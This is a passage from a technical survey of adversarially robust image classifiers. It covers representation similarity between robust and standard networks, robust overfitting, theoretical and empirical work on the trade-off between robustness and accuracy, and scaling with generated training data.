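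In standard networks, the layers formed blocks, with high similarity inside a block and low similarity outside it. In adversarially trained networks, the blocks almost disappeared, and even distant layers were similar. ResNet-18s showed the same pattern under Procrustes similarity and a third measure, SVCCA. As the perturbation budget used in training on CIFAR-10 grew from 2/255 to 16/255, the blocks faded and then vanished. Widening the network brought them back only slightly, and hardly at all at the largest budget.

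Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. They suggest that a larger budget makes the task harder, so the same network has less capacity relative to what it must learn. This is plausible, but blocks are not a reliable sign that layers are doing useful, distinct work. The blocks became stronger when standard networks processed adversarial images, which they misclassified. Two layers could also have high CKA only because the same coarse division of the images, such as animals against vehicles, has the largest spread in both.

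The same pattern appears in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give two altered versions of one image similar embeddings and to keep different images apart. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, compared this method with a version that uses labels and with ordinary supervised learning. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised the similarity between distant layers under all three methods, and also between networks trained by different methods. After standard training, those networks had been similar only in the lower layers.

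Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each layer's responses to clean and perturbed images. In standard networks, CKA between the two fell almost to zero by the last layer, but the early layers, up to a third of the network, were largely unaffected. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that attacks do most of their damage late in the network. In robust networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

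Standard and robust networks had little in common, even with the same architecture and data. A standard WRN-28-10 had 79% accuracy on perturbations computed on a robust WRN-28-10, but 2% on perturbations from a narrower standard network. Awad and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks transfer better than those from standard networks, so this difference probably depends on the networks and budgets involved.

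CKA describes a whole dataset and can miss what happens around a single image. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) applied a set of tiny changes to an image and measured how many remained distinct after passing through the layers. Their measure, stable rank, is Σσᵢ²/σ₁², where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of responses and σ₁ is the largest. It is near 1 if every change moves the embedding in the same direction, and higher if the changes move it in many directions.

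As the training budget grew, networks preserved more of the random noise directions and fewer of the natural ones, such as slight rotations or changes in brightness. This is compatible with robustness because stable rank doesn't depend on the overall size of the response. A robust network may respond weakly to noise in every direction and still have a high stable rank.

### Overfitting in the later layers

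Cianfarani and colleagues compared each layer's embeddings after every epoch with those at the end of training (epoch 100). In the WRN-28-10, the first two of the three blocks of layers were close to their final state after ten epochs, with or without adversarial training. The later layers took longer, and under adversarial training they sometimes changed sharply from one epoch to the next.

After about epoch 30, the loss on perturbed validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling, the usual sign of overfitting. From then on, the later layers moved away from their state at epoch 30, while the early layers hardly changed. By the end of training, a robust WRN-28-10 correctly classified 98.2% of perturbed training images but only 44.2% of perturbed test images.

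Wider networks memorised far more. The narrowest network, a tenth the width of the WRN-28-10, had a robust accuracy of 50.9% on training images and 42.9% on validation images, while the widest had 98.9% and 48.9%. The narrowest network's layers also remained stable throughout training at every budget.

This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the memorisation happens mostly in the later layers. TRADES networks did not show the instability. Cianfarani and colleagues propose regularising the later layers more strongly but did not test whether that helps.

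### The claim that robust networks converge

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, argued that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. If this were true, a researcher who understood one robust network would know a great deal about all the others.

Ordinary comparisons can make two networks look more alike than they are, because many distinct features occur together in photographs. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the examples of eyes and ears, and of wings and cockpits. Suppose one network recognises cats by their eyes and another by their ears. If every cat photograph contains both, the two networks group the cats in the same way, so CKA is high even though they use different features.

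Jones and colleagues separated features that usually occur together, such as a cat's eyes and ears, by using inverted images, each altered to match another image's embedding in one network. If the first network responds to the eyes and the second to the ears, an image inverted through the first should gain eyes but not ears, and its embedding in the second would not match the other image's. Similarity between architectures was much lower on inverted images than on ordinary ones, but it rose as the networks became more robust.

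Low scores for standard networks are unsurprising here, because inversion through them leaves the starting image looking unchanged, and a second network will often respond to the result as it would to the starting image. Inversion through a robust network adds visible traits, which other networks have a better chance of recognising. The rise in similarity is real, but it partly reflects robust networks' reliance on visible features.

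### Shared invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, built a different score from the same kind of image. Their score, STIR, measures whether two images that look alike to network A also look alike to network B:

STIR(B | A) = average of CKA( B(X), B(X′) )

X is a set of ordinary images, and X′ contains an inverted version of each, made by adjusting random noise until its embedding in A matches that of the original image. The formula uses only B's embeddings, and swapping A and B can change the result.

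Each pair consists of two ResNet-18s, A and B, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Adversarial training used an ℓ2 budget of 1. All the scores come from the penultimate layer. The last column shows how often A and B predicted the same class for the inverted images.

| A (used for inversion) | B (tested) | CKA between A and B | STIR | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
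| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.41 | 14% |

The two standard networks are slightly more similar than the two robust ones when measured by CKA, but much less similar when measured by STIR. The standard networks' predictions on the inverted images are consistent with the STIR result.

Neural collapse probably explains much of the high CKA. Nanda and colleagues used training images, which a fully trained standard network places at the corners of a simplex, one corner for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Two perfect simplices have a CKA of 1, no matter which features the networks used. The score of 0.536 between standard and robust networks suggests that the robust ones had not reached neural collapse.

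Robust networks with different architectures also had high STIR scores, and the scores rose when one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. The training method mattered even when accuracy and robustness were similar. STIR between networks trained with Mądry's method, TRADES and a third method called MART was mostly around 0.5, with the closest match between Mądry's method and TRADES.

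All these scores describe typical inverted images. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that A represented the same way as the originals but B represented as differently as possible, STIR fell below 0.1 even for two robust networks. They set this version aside as too pessimistic for comparing networks, but the low scores show that two robust networks are not interchangeable on every input.

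### Other datasets and other measures

Jones and colleagues used only ImageNet and relied heavily on CKA. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with their four measures on ImageNet, ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10. They trained networks with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, stopping at 1 for CIFAR-10 because its images are small. They compared every pair of architectures trained with the same budget on the same dataset.

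| Dataset | Architectures | Similarity on ordinary images as ε grows | Similarity on inverted images as ε grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7 | Rises | Rises |
| ImageNet100 | 4 | No consistent trend, but high | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | No consistent trend, and lower | Rises |

On ImageNet, all four measures supported the original claim, so the result there is not specific to CKA. On the other two datasets, only neighbour overlap correlated significantly with robustness on ordinary images.

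Some of the dissimilarity on CIFAR-10 may come from networks that learned the task badly, which weakens the result. Natural accuracy ranged from 81% to 94% among the standard networks, but from 57% to 86% among those trained with ε = 1. On ImageNet100 the accuracies were closer together, and similarity had less room to rise because it was already high.

Cianfarani and colleagues compared networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, and their results also count against full convergence. Robust networks of different widths were similar in their early layers but diverged in the deeper ones, whereas standard networks showed the reverse.

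### Similar embeddings, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues found that networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness rose, even on ImageNet, where their embeddings became more alike. This is evidence against universality, since universal networks should give the same answers. On inverted images, however, predictions agreed more often as robustness rose, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

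Lower accuracy accounts for part of the fall in agreement. On ImageNet, a standard ResNeXt-50 and a standard DenseNet-161 are each about 77% accurate, so they must both be right on at least 54% of images. When trained with ε = 3, each is about 66% accurate, and the guaranteed overlap drops to 32%. Klabunde and colleagues show that robust networks still agreed much less than their accuracies allow. But agreement rose with robustness when measured on a scale from the lowest to the highest level possible at those accuracies.

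Two networks can also disagree because of their last layers alone. Suppose both give an image the embedding (1, 0.2). In the first network, the weights for "cat" minus the weights for "dog" are (0, 1), so "cat" scores 0.2 higher and the network predicts a cat. In the second, the difference is (−0.3, 1), so "cat" scores 0.1 lower and the network predicts a dog. Every similarity measure would give a perfect score because the embeddings are identical. Neural collapse would mostly prevent this on training images, because it aligns each class's weights with the class mean. But the ImageNet networks trained for only 90 epochs, and those with ε = 3 classified 53% to 70% of ordinary test images correctly, so they had probably not collapsed.

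Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the last layer was responsible for the disagreement. They took the ImageNet networks with ε = 3, froze everything before the last layer and trained a new linear classifier on the embeddings of ordinary images for 30 epochs. The new classifiers were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the original ones, yet they agreed with each other more often than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks, except in pairs that included the poorly performing ResNet-18. Lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement, so the original classifiers must have differed in ways that the embeddings did not require.

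They suggest that the early layers settle first, so the last layer has little time to adapt to the final embeddings. The new classifiers may instead agree because they all learned from the same clean images, whereas each original classifier learned from perturbations designed to fool its own network. Retraining the last layer of the standard networks in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the retraining itself.

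One further result remains unexplained. Klabunde and colleagues split the ImageNet images by whether two robust networks agreed on them. CKA, Procrustes similarity and the topological measure were all *higher* for the images the networks disagreed on. Neighbour overlap was lower, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

### Joining two networks

A more direct test is whether one network can use another's embeddings. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, connected the early layers of one ResNet-18 to the later layers of another through a single linear layer with a constant term. They froze both parts and trained only the new layer on CIFAR-10. The combined network kept its natural accuracy wherever they joined the parts, even when one came from a robust network and the other from a standard one.

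Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was harder to keep. When the joining layer was trained on clean images, joins in the first half of the network destroyed most of the robustness, even between two robust networks. When the joining layer was trained adversarially, two robust networks kept both clean and robust accuracy at every layer. This is good evidence that their representations are compatible, because the two networks came from different research groups and were trained with different methods. The representations may still differ, since the joining layer can rotate, stretch or mix the features before passing them on.

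Joining a robust network to a standard one in this way generally reduced robustness. The main exception was a join near the output, with the robust network supplying the earlier layers and the standard network the later ones. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the clusters that both kinds of network have formed by that depth, which a linear layer can easily match. Joins near the output worked even between networks trained on different tasks, so a match there is weak evidence that two networks use the same features. The match between two robust networks in the earlier layers is stronger evidence.

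## Does robustness cost accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than standard networks do. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this on CIFAR-10 by training the same ResNet with several ℓ∞ budgets. Both robust accuracies in the table are for attacks at the budget in the first column.

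| Budget | Natural accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The standard network had a natural accuracy of 92.20%, and training for robustness at the usual budget of 8/255 lowered this by more than 12 percentage points. Mixing equal numbers of clean and perturbed images in training recovered about five of these points, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

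The effect of adversarial training on natural accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. With few images, adversarial training raised natural accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the perturbed images work like extra training data. With the full training sets, this gain disappeared, and on CIFAR-10 it became a loss. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable or comes from current training methods.

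### An example where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. For example, p could be 0.95, d 10,000 and η 0.03.

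The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. This mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average's sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

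An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only its sign keeps 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer combination of features avoids the conflict. If a classifier's natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

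robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% natural accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

The proof relies on a shift of 2η making the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. In clean data, the strong and weak features indicate different classes mostly when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Under attack, they disagree mostly when the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier can't distinguish these two situations. If it follows the strong feature in a share s of these cases, it loses 0.05s of natural accuracy and gains 0.95s of robust accuracy, a ratio of 1 to 19. It could also gain robust accuracy by predicting the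 opposite class when the strong and weak features agree, but it would lose far more natural accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy.

The theorem applies to every classifier, even one built with full knowledge of the distribution, so more data or a larger network would not remove the tradeoff. It holds only if the strong feature is imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy.

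A second theorem covers a linear classifier (a support vector machine) when p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d. Standard training then gives more than 99% natural accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, and natural and robust accuracy both equal p.

Something similar happens with real images, at least for linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues trained two linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. The standard one gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy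 fell.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on the fact that robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that a classifier classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the trade-off with inputs that are single numbers between 0 and 1. The label alternates at every multiple of ε, the largest perturbation allowed. If ε is 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input is within 0.1 of a boundary, so a perturbation can change any prediction and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but perturbations can't change its answer, so its robust error is also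 50%.

The identity doesn't imply any conflict, since both terms could be zero. It helps show where a network's errors come from. The next table splits the errors of three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, using the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. A stronger attack would increase the boundary error.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
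|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 increases natural error by 3.7 percentage points and reduces boundary error by 11.2 points. A standard network with the same architecture (WRN-34-10) had a natural error of only 4.71%.

An optimiser can't minimise counts of errors directly, because they don't change smoothly with the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each term with a smooth loss that is at least as large, and prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions and classifiers. Training a ResNet-18 with different values of β shows how the exchange rate worsens:

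| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increase in β raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers natural accuracy by about four, while the last raises robust accuracy by one point and lowers natural accuracy by two. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the tradeoff depends heavily on the task.

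### Are real classes far enough apart?

In Zhang and colleagues' example the classes touch, which makes the conflict inevitable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes are that close. For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. They did the same for every test image, again searching the training set. The table gives the smallest distances they found. (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.)

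| Data set | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

They left out a handful of images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were extremely noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

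An attack can turn two images less than 2ε apart into the same image, so a robust classifier needs images from different classes to be at least 2ε apart. All four data sets meet this requirement. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is 0.062 and the smallest distance between images from different classes is 0.212.

Yang and colleagues then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation of size ε, the first distance is at most ε and the others are at least 2r − ε, so the classifier is still correct as long as ε is less than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three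 times the largest perturbation usually allowed.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in image classification. Their theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example, where the two classes overlap because a normally distributed feature can take any value. Yang and colleagues regard this overlap as unrealistic for images.

The measurements support a weaker conclusion, because the classifier in the proof needs every possible image of each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only existing images, but they still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets.

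The separation test is also very easy to pass in high dimensions. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value, so two CIFAR-10 images pass if just one of their 3,072 values differs enough. Data from Tsipras and colleagues' example would pass too. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, even the closest two from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, and a budget of 0.06 requires a difference of only 0.12. Yet the theorem shows that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs from this distribution. So even if the images in a sample are far apart, accuracy and robustness may still conflict on images outside it.

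Even if a good classifier exists, a network may be unable to learn it. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of data distributions with this property. For each distribution, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm also finds a linear classifier with 100% natural accuracy, because the sign of one fragile feature always gives the label. The other features determine the label robustly, but the learner would have to discover the rule. Every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family, barely better than guessing between two classes.

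Researchers usually cite human vision as evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network that didn't use those features would lose some accuracy even if its vision were as good as ours.

### Poor performance on new images

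Whatever is possible in principle, current networks lose accuracy mainly on images they have not seen. Yang and colleagues compared training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD:

| Training | Natural, training images | Natural, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mądry's method | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
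| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The robust networks fit their training images almost perfectly, with and without perturbations, so they are large enough for the training set and the optimiser finds weights that fit it. However, those weights generalise less well to new images than the standard network's do.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can improve this tradeoff. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES at β = 3 raised natural accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training reached a natural accuracy of 95.85% without dropout and 96.66% with it, so the gap between standard training and TRADES shrank from 4.0 points to about 2.6. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where TRADES at β = 6 gained 3.7 points of robust accuracy and almost no natural accuracy, while Mądry's method gained 1.7 points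 of natural accuracy and lost a little robustness. At least some of the accuracy loss therefore comes from the training recipe.

Yang and colleagues also measured each network's sensitivity to small perturbations, defined as the largest change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation, averaged over test images. It was 426 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, 26 for Mądry's method and 13 for TRADES at β = 6. A network trained with a penalty on its gradients scored 29, nearly as low as Mądry's method, but its robust accuracy was only 21.32% and its natural accuracy 80.74%. Reducing a network's sensitivity is evidently not enough to make it robust if it also becomes worse at telling the classes apart.

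Long adversarial training widens the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. In standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images continues to rise, which researchers call robust overfitting. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) reports that a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with Mądry's method had an accuracy against AutoAttack of 48.21% at the best checkpoint and 42.46% at the end of training. With adversarial weight perturbation, a method that also perturbs the network's weights, accuracy fell from 50.57% to 49.95%.

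Natural accuracy instead rose during the same period, from 82.50% to 83.99%. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't explain the loss of natural accuracy, and stopping training early to avoid overfitting lowers natural accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### How large is the loss now?

The loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images has shrunk a great deal since 2019. The last row of the next table is the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of RobustBench models. The other rows come from Zhang and colleagues, an older RobustBench table reproduced in Carlini's *Initial Query*, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255 (0.031 for the 2019 network).

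| Year | Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WRN-34-10, standard training | 95.29% | Not reported |
| 2019 | WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16, 500 million training samples, mostly generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2026 | Most robust RobustBench entry | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, measured against the standard network of 2019, fell from 10.4 points to 1.7. This comparison understates the loss for the recent networks, because the standard network was smaller and was not trained on the additional images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which would make the loss around six points. A fair comparison would require training the same large network on the same generated images with and without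 attacks.

These scores also depend on AutoAttack, and designers could tune their defences to it without making them robust in general. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to test each RobustBench entry with attacks designed for it, especially when AutoAttack outputs a warning that its result may be too high.

Accuracy falls more on ImageNet. In Klabunde and colleagues' networks, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 reduced natural accuracy from about 77% to about 66%. Engstrom and colleagues used the same budget on Restricted ImageNet, where the network only has to recognise broad groups of animals, and accuracy fell by 5.6 points. The architectures weren't all the same, but the difference is consistent with the idea that robust networks discard fine detail, which matters most for telling similar classes apart.

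Architecture has a large effect on accuracy on ImageNet as well. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust vision networks, reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. A VGG13, an early convolutional network, did worst, with 49.14% natural and 23.08% robust accuracy. A small vision transformer beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 1.33 points in natural accuracy and 4.30 points in robust accuracy.

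### Larger networks and generated images

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from additional training images. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the second term of TRADES could also use unlabelled images, because it needs no labels. In robust self-training, a standard network labels the additional images and the robust network learns from those labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this method with TRADES by training the robust network to match the standard network's predictions on both the clean and the perturbed versions of the additional images.

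The additional images matter more than the loss function. Yang and colleagues tested robust self-training with only the labelled CIFAR-10 images. It reached 83.87% natural and 41.75% robust accuracy, about the same as Mądry's method.

Later researchers produced the images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much this helps. They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 to 316 million weights, with TRADES at β = 5. The training sets contained between 5 and 100 million generated images, and seven versions of the image generators provided different levels of quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score that is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. To their results they fitted a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

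L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

L is the loss on test images, which mixes natural and adversarial performance. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E depend on image quality. One fit gave E = 0.56 for the second-best generator, which had an FID of 1.76, and E = 0.48 for hypothetical images as good as real ones.

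The best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate if the generated images are good, but to put more of it into the network if they come from the worst generator, because extra images then help less. By this standard, the leading network of 2023 was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and 93.11% natural accuracy.

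Their best network used 500 million training samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The real images helped but were not essential, since a network trained only on generated images reached 93.27% natural and 71.7% robust accuracy.

Natural and robust accuracy rose together in this work, so improving one does not always require sacrificing the other. A trade-off may well remain for a fixed network and data set, as the experiments with β show, but more and better data allow higher accuracy of both kinds.

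The improvement also takes a great deal of computation. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network needed. They equate this to 25,000 high-end processors running for 3,000 years. The prediction extends far beyond anything they trained, so the exact limit is quite uncertain. But robust accuracy has risen slowly since their work, from 73.71% in 2024 to 75.28% for the leading entry in Bunzel's comparison.

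### When the perturbation changes the right answer

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer belonged to their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of their team classified each attacked image and then its unaltered version. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If they classified all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the limit from the fitted formula. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the attacked images correctly.

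An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had produced a fairly convincing picture of something else. In the rest, no object was clearly visible. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

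This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what people see in a 32 by 32 pixel image. The figure of 90% is less reliable. Only three people took part, all the authors' colleagues, and they knew the study's purpose. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the *unaltered* versions, so perhaps three or four of the ten missing points are unrelated to the attack. The attacks also targeted a network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

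The result also weakens the argument from separated classes. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart in the ℓ∞ norm for a perturbation budget of 8/255, yet some perturbations within that budget make people see a deer instead of a horse. A classifier that still labeled such an image "horse" would count as robust, but its label would differ from the one people give.

Invalid images might also explain some of the lost natural accuracy. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that training attacks can produce them too. If an attack makes a horse image look like a deer, training the network to label it "horse" could make the network worse at recognising real deer. How often this happens and how much it lowers accuracy are unknown.

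### Methods that aim to keep natural accuracy

The simplest method is to choose a small β in TRADES and accept less robustness. Other methods try to get a better exchange rate.

Gowda and colleagues' method, CURE, starts from a standard network and changes only some of its weights during adversarial training. In a preliminary experiment, they divided a ResNet-18 into four blocks of layers and retrained one or more blocks on perturbed images while freezing the others. Retraining only the first block lowered both natural and robust accuracy, while retraining later blocks did less harm. They concluded that some weights should keep what they learned from clean images.

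CURE makes this choice automatically. For each weight w it computes a score

α · ‖∂L(x_nat)/∂w‖ + (1 − α) · ‖∂L(x_adv)/∂w‖

where x_nat is the clean image and x_adv the perturbed one. A high score means that changing the weight would strongly affect the loss on one or both. At each step, the algorithm freezes the weights with the lowest scores and updates the rest. It also keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slowly changing average of earlier ones, and penalises the main network for giving different answers from this copy.

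The next table shows results for CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack for robust accuracy.

| Training | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, robust | WRN-34-10, natural | WRN-34-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 82.78% | 44.63% | 85.17% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 82.41% | 48.37% | 84.73% | 52.95% |
| CURE | 86.76% | 49.69% | 87.05% | 52.10% |

On the ResNet-18, CURE has higher natural and robust accuracy than TRADES. On the larger network, its natural accuracy is 2.3 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower. CURE's robust accuracy also didn't fall towards the end of training.

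The comparison with Mądry's method is less convincing. In a separate table on robust overfitting, Gowda and colleagues list 85.90% natural and 53.42% robust accuracy for Mądry's method on a WRN-34-10, taken at its best checkpoint. That robust accuracy is over nine points higher than the figure above, and against this result CURE gains only about one point of natural accuracy and loses about one point of robustness. The same table includes IDBH, a method that alters training images in more varied ways, with 88.61% and 55.83% on the WRN-34-10. It beats CURE on both measures without freezing any weights. CURE's benefit is therefore clearest on the smaller network, and even there it is small compared with the gains from using generated images.

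Another approach is to average the probabilities from a standard and a robust classifier. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the average gives the robust classifier a weight of 0.75 and the standard one a weight of 0.25. For an attacked photograph of a cat, the standard classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0 and the robust one gives it 0.7. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, so the combined classifier still answers "cat". For an unaltered photograph of another cat, the robust classifier gives "cat" only 0.4, while the standard one gives it 1. The average is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55, so the combined classifier is correct where the robust one alone would be wrong.

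This works only if the robust classifier is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. If the robust classifier had given the attacked cat 0.6, the mixture would have given it 0.45 and chosen "dog". MixedNUTS, a method of this kind that needs no further training of the two classifiers, came third in the older RobustBench table that Carlini reproduces. The top entry in that table had a robust accuracy of 71.07%, and the best entry from 2024 had 69.71%.

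AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), uses adversarial examples to *raise* natural accuracy and doesn't aim for robustness within a budget. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. Clean and perturbed images have different averages and spreads, so training on both can produce settings that suit neither. AdvProp normalises the two kinds of image separately during training and uses only the settings for clean images afterwards. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network of the time, by 0.7 percentage points. A network that Tsipras and colleagues trained on clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images without separate normalisation lost 7.5 points at a budget of 8/255.

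## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

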